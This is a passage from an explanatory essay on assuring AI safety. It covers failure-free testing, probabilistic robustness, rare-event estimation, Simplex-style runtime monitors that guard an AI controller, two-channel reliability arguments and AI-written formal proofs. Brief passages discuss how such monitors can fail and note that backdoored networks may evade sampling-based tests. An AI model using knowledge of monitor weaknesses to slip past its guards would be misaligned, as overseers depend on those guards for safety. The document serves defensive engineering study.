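The confidence level is 1 − a. To support the claim "below 1 in 10,000" at 95% confidence, the tester sets p = 0.0001 and a = 0.05. Then ln(0.05) is −2.99573 and ln(0.9999) is −0.000100005. Their ratio is 29,955.8, so the test needs 29,956 demands without a failure. At 99% confidence it needs 46,050. The number of demands n needed at 95% confidence is approximately 3/p.

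The strongest practical argument for probabilistic guarantees is that the formula does not depend on the system's size or design. The same 29,956 demands are enough for a collision-avoidance network with 300 units and for a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters, whereas exact verification can become exponentially harder as unstable units are added.

The amount of testing needed depends instead on the failure limit p. A limit ten times lower requires a test ten times longer, so the lowest targets, such as one in a billion, are far beyond ordinary testing. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves the same inverse relationship for the labelled safety data that its method needs.

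A single failure also breaks the clean-test plan. A plan that permits one failure needs about 47,400 demands for the same claim, and the tester must choose the plan in advance. Otherwise the tester could simply carry on until the result looked good. (Conformal prediction, a related technique, uses past errors to give each new input a set of answers that contains the right one with a stated probability.)

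### Probabilistic robustness

Many researchers apply the same idea to random changes around a single input. Probabilistic robustness is the share of those changes that leave the output correct:

PR(x, γ) = P[f(x′) = y],  with x′ drawn at random from within distance γ of x

Here f is the network, y is the correct answer and γ is the largest permitted change. The definition needs a noise distribution, which determines how likely each x′ is. Adversarial robustness concerns whether any change within γ causes an error, while probabilistic robustness concerns how likely a change is to cause one. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, considers probabilistic robustness more relevant for large models that nobody is attacking, because for them "ensuring the AE [adversarial example] risk remains below an acceptable threshold is sufficient".

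Worst-case and probabilistic robustness can differ widely. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 image classifiers by various methods and measured both. A conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network had an average probabilistic robustness of 97.64% under random noise of size 0.03 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1), but its accuracy under the strongest attacks was 0.0%. Practically every image had nearby variants that the network misclassified, but random noise seldom produced one.

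The 97.64% covers only the images that the network classified correctly without noise, which were 94.85% of the total. Multiplying the two gives about 92.6% of all images correct under noise, ignoring any wrong answers that the noise corrects. Zhao's formula compares the network's answer on x′ with its answer on x, not with the correct label, so a network that gives the same wrong answer on x and every x′ scores 100% for that image. The result also depends on the type of noise, as the same network at size 0.12 kept 47.07% of its correct answers under uniform noise and 30.6% under Gaussian noise.

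### Multi-level splitting

Plain sampling wastes most of its effort when failures are rare. Webb and colleagues adapted multi-level splitting, a technique physicists published in 1951, to reach rare failures through a series of near misses. The method needs a score s(x) that measures how close an input comes to failure. For an image classifier, the score is the network's output for the strongest wrong class minus its output for the right one. It is negative when the answer is correct and reaches zero at the point of failure. The method then works as follows:

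1. Draw, say, 1,000 random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of the inputs reach, and discard the others.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
4. Set a higher level in the same way, and continue until the level reaches zero.

The probability of failure is the product of the probabilities at each stage:

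P(failure) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K

With six stages at 0.1 each, the product is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the samples at each stage were independent, the method's 6,000 samples would give an estimate with a relative standard error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need more than 18 million samples to match that.

The sample count doesn't include the small steps, each of which can require another run of the network. Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that judges whether the paths of two cars will collide. They used 10,000 samples per stage and 1,000 steps for each sample, so one stage could take ten million runs. Exact verification of all 500 of the network's properties showed that 172 could fail. Splitting identified all 172, typically in about three seconds per property, while ten billion plain samples took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the rarest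 failures. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two.

The method needs a score that rises gradually as inputs get closer to causing a failure, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show which inputs are closer. A backdoor that responds only to an exact trigger might leave the score flat until the trigger appears. The result is also an estimate rather than a proven bound, since the copies may remain too similar to the inputs they came from. When the estimate falls below a preset minimum, the method stops and returns zero, even though failures may still exist. Webb and colleagues add that the method may be unsuitable against a capable attacker.

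Schwarzer and Niekum worry in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) that splitting could be dangerous when failures are severe, because it works by provoking many of them.

### Bounds from the network's weights

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, calculate a bound from the network's weights without any sampling. They start with the linear bounds that worst-case verifiers use. Let the margin be the network's output for the right class minus its output for a rival class. Within a box that allows each pixel to change by up to ε, the verifier finds a list of weights A and a constant d such that

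margin(x) ≥ A·x + d

In the worst case, every pixel changes in the most harmful direction, which lowers the right-hand side by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Random changes mostly cancel out. If they are independent and symmetric around zero, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(margin > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖²))

Here μ, which must be positive, is the value of A·x + d for the unaltered image, and ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

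For an image of 784 pixels in which every weight is 1, the worst case lowers the bound by 784ε. Random noise lowers it by more than about 120ε with probability at most 1 in 10,000. If A and d stayed the same, the network could therefore tolerate noise six and a half times as large by accepting that small risk. In practice, a larger box makes the linear bounds looser, which removes most of the gain. With the better of two bounding methods, the tolerated change grew by 78.9% on a tiny digit-reading network with two layers of 20 units, and by 15.8% and 10.6% on two larger CIFAR-10 networks. Each figure is an average over ten images.

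The 99.99% that Weng and colleagues call "confidence" is the probability that random noise leaves the answer unchanged. It isn't a confidence level, because the method draws no test sample. A more serious problem is the assumption that noise is independent across pixels, since fog or a dirty lens affects neighbouring pixels together. They also give a version for correlated Gaussian noise, but it is only approximate because the noise can fall outside the box where the linear bounds hold. If each of 784 pixels independently stays inside 99.7% of the time, all of them stay inside in only about one draw in ten.

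### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory estimates the chance of an event more extreme than any yet observed. *NsBM-GAT* (2025), a study of traffic crashes, describes the two usual methods. The first is to divide the observations into blocks, keep the largest from each and fit a generalised extreme value distribution. The second is to keep every observation above a high threshold and fit a generalised Pareto distribution. The mathematical basis is a theorem about the largest of many independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches a limit as the number of draws grows, the limit must belong to the generalised extreme value family.

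Suppose each drive is scored for danger, and a score above 9 means a collision. One drive in 100 scores above 5, one in 1,000 above 6 and one in 10,000 above 7. If the pattern continues, one in a million scores above 9, so an analyst can estimate the collision rate without observing a collision.

Studies of road traffic often measure the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. A gap of zero or less means a crash. He and colleagues give the probability of a crash as 1 − G(0), where G is the distribution fitted to the largest values of the gap with its sign reversed. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, a 2026 review, describes one use of extreme value theory with sensor data from self-driving cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

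He and colleagues warn that the theory's assumptions often fail in practice and that the fitted parameters contain errors. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing the road testing that driver-assistance systems need, including extreme value analysis. Several of these methods looked promising, but all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

The record with neural networks is mixed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) presents CLEVER, a method that estimates how large a disturbance to an image a network can withstand. CLEVER samples how steeply the network's output changes around the image and extrapolates to the steepest possible change. Webb and colleagues object that the estimate is often larger than a disturbance already known to fool the network, so it can't serve as a safe lower limit.

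Schwarzer and Niekum examined a newer method that gives each test input a risk score and fits a straight line to the highest scores, plotted against their frequency on a logarithmic scale. The forecast relies on the line staying straight far beyond the test data and on the test including the kinds of input that will score highest in use. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word as the risk score. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which is the dangerous kind of error. Training models to make the forecast more accurate reduced its squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password game and a simple grid world.

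### Proof for some scenarios, statistics for the rest

He and colleagues would use both kinds of guarantee. Engineers first prove that the system never fails within a set of scenarios, Ω, and then use statistics to limit the risk from everything outside it. This can greatly shorten testing. Suppose Ω covers 99% of demands. To keep the overall probability of failure no higher than 1 in 10,000, the system may fail on up to 1 in 100 of the remaining demands. By the failure-free formula, 299 tests from outside Ω with no failures support that 1-in-100 limit at 95% confidence. Without the proof, supporting the overall limit would take 29,956 failure-free tests. The testers must know that Ω covers 99% of demands, and they must draw test cases from the other 1% in the proportions in which they occur in use.

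If the tests take place in a simulator, three possible errors count against the result:

observed failure share + sampling error + system gap + environment gap < θ

The system gap is the error from differences between the simulated machine and the real one. The environment gap is the error from differences between simulated and real roads, weather and people. Running more simulated drives shrinks only the sampling error. Suppose the observed failure rate is 2 in 100,000 and the sampling error is 1 in 100,000. To keep the total below 1 in 10,000, the two gaps together must add less than 7 in 100,000. He and colleagues suggest ways to estimate the gaps, such as comparing matched runs in simulation and reality, but describe the calculation as an open challenge. Until somebody solves it for a given system, simulated results mainly describe how the machine behaves in the simulator and do not prove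 how reliable it is in reality.

### From a component to a system

Even a correct error rate for a neural network does not establish how safe the whole system is. Suppose a car's camera network misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the car brakes if the network detects the pedestrian in any of three successive frames. If the misses are independent, the network misses the pedestrian in all three frames once in a million encounters. If a dirty lens causes every miss and affects all three frames alike, this happens once in a hundred encounters. At ten pedestrians an hour, the car fails to brake once per 100,000 hours in the first case and once per ten hours in the second, although the network's error rate per frame is the same in both.

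An engineer therefore needs a system model, which describes how the network interacts with the other software, the hardware and any backup. According to Bensalem and colleagues, the network's overall error rate is enough for this model if its failures are unrelated to those of other components, but if the failures tend to occur together, the engineer needs the probability of an error on the particular input the network is processing.

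In Zhao's approach, the engineer first chooses a measure for the whole system, such as probability of failure on demand or failure rate, and an acceptable limit, then sets up the robustness test to match. The noise should follow the operational profile, γ should come from the system's specification, and an error should count only if it would make the system fail. Mistaking a lorry for open road could be fatal, for example, but mistaking it for a bus may make no difference to braking. The final figure must also include the uncertainty in each component estimate, because a system-level claim can't be more certain than the estimates it depends on. Researchers have made initial attempts at this, but Zhao lists a complete worked example, from noise around single inputs to the safety of a whole system, as an open problem.

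## The case for proving the safeguards around the AI

Dependability engineers, who work on systems such as flight controls and reactor protection, treat safety as a property of the whole system. They would leave the AI unproven and limit what it can do with a separate component that is simple enough to prove correct.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) contrast this with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, which looks for evidence about the AI itself. They describe three ways to make a system dependable: build it without faults, build it to tolerate faults, or arrange for it to fail harmlessly and recover, as when a failed train comes to a halt. Building without faults requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a neural network. They therefore treat the AI as an unreliable part and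 rely mainly on tolerating its faults. They regard the proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI as speculative.

Since before modern AI, engineers have had to put bought-in software of unknown quality into critical systems, and they learned to isolate it. They separate the parts that prevent harm from the parts that do the everyday work, and keep the safety parts as small as possible because complexity causes faults and makes them harder to find. They also have to make sure the everyday software can't interfere with the safety parts, for instance by overwriting their memory. This approach requires a clear statement of what counts as dangerous, which is often much easier to write than a full description of good behaviour.

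### Runtime assurance

The standard form of this arrangement is runtime assurance. Its best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Sha gave the general argument in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but lacks a proof, a simple fallback controller that performs less well, and a runtime monitor that decides which of them is in charge. Many times a second, it goes through the same cycle:

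1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as a steering angle or an acceleration.
2. The monitor reads the state of the system and works out whether the fallback could still keep everything safe after one more cycle under the complex controller.
3. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the monitor hands control to the fallback.
4. The fallback brings the system to a safe state. Some designs return control to the complex controller once there is plenty of margin again.

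The second step contains the switching condition, and the hard part is timing it. The monitor must trigger the switch before the system is in danger, because the fallback needs time and space to act.

Take a car travelling towards a stationary obstacle at speed v. The fallback brakes at a rate b. The AI may accelerate the car at up to a, and a time t passes between one check and the moment the brakes would bite after the next. The monitor may leave the AI in charge only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

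d > v·t + ½a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b)

The first two terms are the furthest the car can travel before braking starts, and the last is its stopping distance from the highest speed it could have reached by then. At 20 metres a second, with b = 5, a = 3 and t = 0.2 seconds, the limit is 46.5 metres, while the car's stopping distance at its present speed is only 40 metres. If the monitor used the 40-metre figure and the AI was accelerating, the car would hit the obstacle at about 8 metres a second.

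Call a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from there on. Engineers prove that the monitor leaves the AI in charge only when every command the AI could give leads to another recoverable state. They also prove that the fallback keeps the system safe from any recoverable state. If the system starts in a recoverable state, it then stays safe for as long as it runs. This worst-case guarantee assumes nothing about the AI except the physical limits on its commands, so it holds even if the AI has a billion parameters or a planted backdoor. It does assume that the distance reading is right, that the brakes deliver b and that the computer meets its deadlines.

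A collision-avoidance network that Boeing developed shows why such a monitor would be useful. Cofer (2023) describes how engineers analysed the network with Marabou, a verifier for neural networks. The network always turned the aircraft away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor could catch an error like that without diagnosing it, because it only has to detect that the gap is closing and that time for a standard escape turn is running out.

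The clearest results from aviation come from a system that guards a human pilot, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The US Air Force has fitted it to F-16 fighters since 2014 because pilots sometimes faint in hard turns or lose track of the ground. The system constantly predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled level and pulled up sharply, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre. It acts at almost the last possible moment because pilots would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a turn, and his jet dived at more than 600 knots before the system pulled it up. By early 2019, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least seven pilots.

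Those seven pilots are good evidence that a simple guard can make up for an unreliable controller, even one that has stopped working. To estimate the guard's probability of failure on demand, we would also need to know how many times it was needed and did not work. Its developers relied heavily on simulation and flight tests, rather than a complete mathematical proof, to make the case for installing it.

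### Why the failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

A guarded system does harm only if the AI does something dangerous and the guard fails to stop it. Suppose the AI fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the guard on 1 in 100. As with the camera's successive frames, we can multiply these rates to get 1 in 100,000 only if the failures are independent. If the guard fails whenever the AI does, the system still fails on 1 demand in 1,000.

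John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). At the time, many engineers hoped to get very reliable software by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. The students separately wrote 27 programs, which the researchers ran on a million random inputs.

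Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two inputs. Programmers who had never worked together had made mistakes on the same difficult geometric cases.

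The programmers were students and the task was small, so the factor of ten is no guide to other systems. But its cause is general, because some inputs are harder than others for anyone who attempts the problem. Kelly and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI models. A second program or model usually still helps, but nobody can calculate how much from the two failure rates alone. Testers would have to measure how often both fail together, which requires the very long tests they hoped to avoid.

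### A channel that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way around this in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). A reactor might have two separate shutdown channels, either of which can stop it. Channel A is elaborate and has a known probability of failure on demand. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail on any demand in its working life. Engineers can't be sure that B is perfect, but after proving its software correct they may consider it very likely.

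The new step is to replace the probability that B fails with the probability that B is imperfect. An imperfect channel might fail on many demands or on only one, while a perfect one fails on none. B can therefore fail only if it is imperfect, and so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The multiplication is valid because A's failure depends on which demand arrives, while B's imperfection was settled when engineers finished building it. Hard demands make two channels fail together, but they don't affect whether B is perfect.

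If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, both fail on at most 1 demand in 100,000. The careless multiplication gave the same figure, but without a valid argument for it. The figure is also cautious, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

For a guarded AI, A is the AI and B is the monitor with its fallback. By the formula for failure-free tests, 2,995 demands without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the AI fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. Supporting 1 in 100,000 for the whole system by testing alone would take almost 300,000 failure-free demands. A proof about a small program thus replaces about 297,000 tests. The overall guarantee is still probabilistic, but this is a more modest and perhaps more practical use of proof than certifying the network.

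The calculation assumes that the figure for A comes from demands that follow the operational profile, and there is still a 5% chance that the test result is misleading. The 1 in 100 for B is a judgement, and two experts could reasonably reach different numbers from the same proof. Bloomfield and Rushby treat such confidence as a subjective probability, so being 95% confident in the engineering means allowing a 5% chance that faults remain. Perfection here refers only to the absence of design faults. A perfect program still cannot shut anything down if its computer loses power, so engineers have to account for hardware failures separately.

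Shared mistakes are the most serious threat. If the same misunderstanding of the plant went into both channels, both could fail on the same demand, and learning that B is imperfect would be a reason to think worse of A. Suppose the chance of such a shared mistake is C, and assume pessimistically that it makes both channels fail every time. The bound becomes

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

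If C is only 1 in 10,000, the total risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared mistake, so a better proof of B's code would hardly reduce it.

### Cheaper proofs of ordinary software

The monitor, the switch and the fallback are ordinary programs, so engineers can prove properties of them with methods that do not work on large neural networks. Until recently they seldom did, because of the work involved. The best-known such proof is for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. A guarded system needs this separation so that the AI cannot interfere with its monitor. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) notes that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for a kernel of 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of program.

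Language models have quickly changed how formal proofs are written. A formal proof is a kind of program, and a small piece of software called a proof checker accepts or rejects it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that this makes writing proofs an unusually good task for a language model. If the model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again, so the user has to trust only the checker.

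Less than a year later, Anthropic's security researchers and the company Theorem applied the idea to 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on automatically generated inputs to see whether they crash. Each test has an entry point, a short program that feeds one input to the library. Claude turned these tests into theorems that cover every input up to a certain size.

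The proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes. They assume a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a type of processor. The guarantee does not cover code that the entry points never reach.

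*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. OpenNET's Russian-language *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody would pay people to write proofs that long. The attempt also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the existing tests had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of its allotted memory) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files. Separately, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows its published standard. This is a stronger result because it concerns what the program does as well as whether it crashes.

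Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code system proves properties beyond the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on the reference software for the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. The properties include forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation becomes private again after such a theft. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, and the proofs apply to the unmodified machine code. The work took four weeks, according to *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). The system found no new flaws in the current version. On older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that no proof was possible, which is some evidence that the specifications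 are strict enough to exclude real flaws.

Human experts still reviewed every specification, and the agents flagged about 1% of the code for a second human review. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that the proofs rely on about 26,000 lines that the checker cannot verify, made up of the specifications and the description of how the processor behaves. That is only 0.4% of the proof, but three times as long as the seL4 kernel. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proof covers only a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the entire Signal library. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the same division of labour for a cryptographic library used in Windows, with agents writing the proofs and people reviewing the main properties.

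These results should lower P(B is imperfect) for the engineer of a guarded system, or at least make a low value practical for ordinary products, but they can't bring it to zero. *who watches the watchers* describes how testing a verified zlib program with generated inputs exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the unproven software the program runs on. The specification can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells formal verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification has become the bottleneck now that proofs take little effort to produce. In the braking example, a monitor could have a correct proof that it never crashes and still use the dry-road braking rate in the rain.

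Cryptography and file formats are also well suited to proof because their inputs are strings of bytes, which a program receives exactly. A monitor in a car or robot, by contrast, has to find out what is happening around it.

### What the monitor has to see

The switching condition for the car depends on d, the distance to the obstacle. If the obstacle is a pedestrian at dusk, the best way to measure d may be a camera with a neural network, the kind of component the guard was supposed to compensate for. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that in many systems, guards that perceive their surroundings without AI are difficult to build. They conclude that such systems need evidence about the AI as well as guards around it.

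This weakens the two-channel argument, because the bound depends on a real chance that the monitor is perfect. A monitor that contains a neural network has almost no such chance, since every large image classifier gets some inputs wrong. P(B is imperfect) is then close to 1, and the bound guarantees only that the whole system fails no more often than the AI. To claim more, engineers have to show how rarely the two networks miss the same pedestrian, which is the problem Knight and Leveson exposed. Proving that the monitor does its arithmetic correctly doesn't help them show this.

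Sometimes engineers can avoid the problem by giving the monitor less to perceive. The F-16's system looks up the terrain in a stored map, so it needs only its own position. This works because mountains don't move. Aircraft can broadcast their positions to one another, and a factory can surround a robot with light beams that cut the power when somebody steps through them. A car's monitor might use radar to detect something solid ahead without identifying it. But that monitor will also brake for harmless objects, and it may miss a child who is about to run out from behind a van, because the child is not yet in the car's path.

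Where the guard needs AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest arranging guards in layers. The first might use a neural network to perceive the scene, with a simpler or different guard monitoring it, and so on down to a conventional component that engineers can prove. They would also use different kinds of sensor and divide the operating conditions into small, well-understood portions. Each measure plausibly reduces the risk, but none provides a number for the formula. The conventional component at the bottom also protects people only from the dangers it can detect.

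Guards can also cause accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a fire suppression system brings new hazards, and they list the Boeing 737 MAX among the disasters in which parts of a system interacted in unforeseen ways. Two of these planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Even rare false alarms matter when the target is strict. If a monitor intervenes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and one such intervention in 10,000 ends in a crash, the guard alone causes one crash per ten million hours, a hundred times the rate that aviation allows for catastrophic failures.

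### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

The Simplex proof also needs a fallback that is safe from every recoverable state. Stopping is an excellent fallback for a train and, at least for the nuclear reaction, for a reactor. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback must fly and eventually land it, which takes a much larger program and a harder proof. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws from the well-tried 747. Engineers had this controller because people already knew how to fly an airliner by conventional means.

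Cars fall in between, since stopping is usually safe but can be dangerous on a motorway or a level crossing. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by the company Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and carried out its standard safety manoeuvre of pulling over, which dragged her about six metres. Staying put would have been the right fallback, but the software could have correctly chosen it only by detecting where she was.

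For some tasks the only alternative to the AI is a person. A hospital can send doubtful scans to a radiologist if one is available and the patient can wait. But a driver who has been reading for an hour can't take over a car in two seconds. The monitor would have to alert the driver earlier, perhaps half a minute before the danger, and predicting traffic that far ahead is itself a task developers use AI for. Other tasks have no harmless default. A system that decides which of two emergency calls gets the last ambulance does harm if it chooses badly or doesn't choose, and a monitor could detect a bad choice only if it could work out the better one. Engineers can still check simple things about such a system, for instance that it never sends an ambulance that is already in use or lets a call wait beyond a fixed time without alerting a dispatcher, but the quality of the decision still depends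 on the AI.

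## How a probabilistic guarantee must be stated for safety-critical use

If a guard relies on AI for perception, or has nothing safe to switch to, engineers need to know how often the AI fails. If a supplier says only that its pedestrian detector is "99.9% reliable", an engineer can't use that number in a safety calculation. It could mean that the detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand or that it fails on one video frame in a thousand, and the test could have been on a sunny track or on a wet street at night.

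### Rebuilding the claim part by part

A probabilistic guarantee must first define the failure event, the exact outcome that counts as a failure. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains how BMW made the safety case for its first system that lets the driver look away from the road. One of its example requirements is that the car must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and place them to within one metre along the road. According to the paper, no current perception system can do this with certainty. The guarantee should cover whether the car detects the pedestrian early enough to stop, rather than how many frames it gets wrong, since one missed frame seldom matters if the next one is right. False alarms need their own limit, because a detector that reports a pedestrian in every frame would never miss one.

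The unit of the failure rate matters just as much. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters. A city taxi that meets ten pedestrians an hour will miss one every 100 hours on average. A car that stays on motorways and meets one pedestrian every 100 hours will miss one every 100,000 hours. A developer who reports misses per mile can therefore improve the figure simply by driving more motorway miles.

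The operational profile specifies which encounters count and how common each kind is. BMW's system works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, where a person on foot is probably a road worker or somebody whose car has broken down. Tests at city crossings are weak evidence about such encounters. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to show that their data sample the operating conditions independently and in the right proportions. Developers can check this with standard statistical tests for simple quantities such as altitude or brightness, but EASA warns that this may be too shallow for images because nobody can list every possible background.

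The 99.9% might also be a test score rather than a lower bound on reliability. A detector that misses once in 1,000 test encounters scores 99.9%, but at 95% confidence that result supports only the claim that it is at least 99.5% reliable. Supporting 99.9% at the same confidence takes 2,995 encounters without a miss, by the formula for failure-free tests. A supplier who left out the confidence level could claim 99.9% after only 693 encounters without a miss, using 50% confidence, which means the method is wrong up to half the time.

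Readers of the claim also need to know what evidence produced the number. Werling and colleagues give an example in which a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The authors estimate each sensor's probability of failure by adding one to its misses and two to the number of encounters, which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. (This is the average of all possible failure probabilities, weighted by how well each fits the data.) If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

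p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many. The figures were chosen for clarity rather than realism, and the saving depends on independence. The result is also an average estimate, not an upper bound. Using a 95% upper bound for each sensor instead gives about 6.2 in 100,000, and the confidence that all three bounds hold may be as low as 85%. A reader given only "1.1 in 100,000" can't tell which of these calculations the supplier did.

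The claim must name one exact version of the system. A retrained network is a different system, and even rounding a network's weights to fit it on a smaller chip can change its answers. EASA asks developers to document such changes and assess their effects. A function approved for one airport may need a new approval for another. Keeping the version fixed is harder when the model belongs to another company. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the provider may change the model without notice, and that the evidence then describes a version no longer in use.

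Some conditions, such as a new camera, a new city or thick fog, should void the guarantee, and they must be conditions that somebody can detect. *Science of Safe AI* notes that a runtime monitor usually lacks the correct answer to compare with the AI's output, so the car can't count the pedestrians it missed. But it can measure visibility, and engineers can later check a sample of recordings by hand.

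A complete version of the supplier's claim might read:

> Version 4.2 of the detector, running on its production camera and computer, misses the pedestrian in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, at 95% confidence. A miss is a failure to report the pedestrian in time for the car to stop. An encounter is a pedestrian crossing a city street with a speed limit of up to 50 km/h, and the rate applies to the mix of light and weather that the fleet recorded in 2026. The detector had no misses in a random sample of 2,995 separate encounters from that mix, which did not overlap with the training data. The claim lapses if the software, camera or service area changes, if visibility falls below 100 metres, or if checks of recordings show a higher rate of misses.

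The detector may still not be good enough. If a fleet meets 10,000 pedestrians a day, a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 means an average of ten failures a day. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 still means an average of one a day, or 365 a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the rest of the car does after a miss.

### Conformal prediction

The claim above takes the detector's answers as they are and estimates how often they are wrong. Conformal prediction, a technique that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, widens a model's answers until they are right as often as the user requires. In the braking example, the runtime monitor needed the distance d to an obstacle. Suppose a neural network estimates d from a camera image. The dangerous error is to overestimate it, because the monitor then brakes too late. The method works as follows:

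1. Collect n encounters that the developers did not use in training, and measure the true distance in each. These are the calibration data.
2. Give each encounter a score, s = estimated distance − true distance. A positive score means that the pedestrian was closer than the network estimated.
3. Choose the permitted error rate, α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. Call this score q.
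4. In use, subtract q from every estimate before passing it to the monitor.

The guarantee is

P(true distance ≥ estimate − q) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 calibration encounters and α = 5%, k is 950. If the 950th score is 1.8 metres, the monitor treats an estimate of 40 metres as 38.2 metres.

The proof starts by adding the new encounter's score to the 999 calibration scores and sorting the list. If nothing distinguishes the new encounter from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. The probability that it falls among the lowest 950, and so does not exceed q, is therefore 950/1,000. This holds for a network of any size or design, because the proof uses no facts about the network. A poor network gets a larger q, so the car has to keep a greater distance. For a classifier, the same method returns a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", instead of a distance.

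This guarantee is weaker than it looks because the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 999 encounters, about one calibration set in twenty gives a q that is large enough in fewer than 93.8% of encounters. The difference between the average and a single calibration set matters more when failures must be rare. For α = 1 in 10,000, the method needs at least 9,999 calibration encounters, and with that many, q is the largest error among them. The average guarantee holds, but there is about a 37% chance that the developer's particular q will be too small in more than 1 in 10,000 encounters. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 29,956 encounters, the same number as a failure-free test requires. The numbers match because in both cases the developer needs enough random encounters that they are unlikely to have all missed the worst 1 in 10,000.

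### What an average can hide

Suppose 90% of encounters happen in clear weather and 10% in fog. The adjusted distance is safe in 99.5% of the clear encounters but only 55% of the foggy ones. The overall rate is

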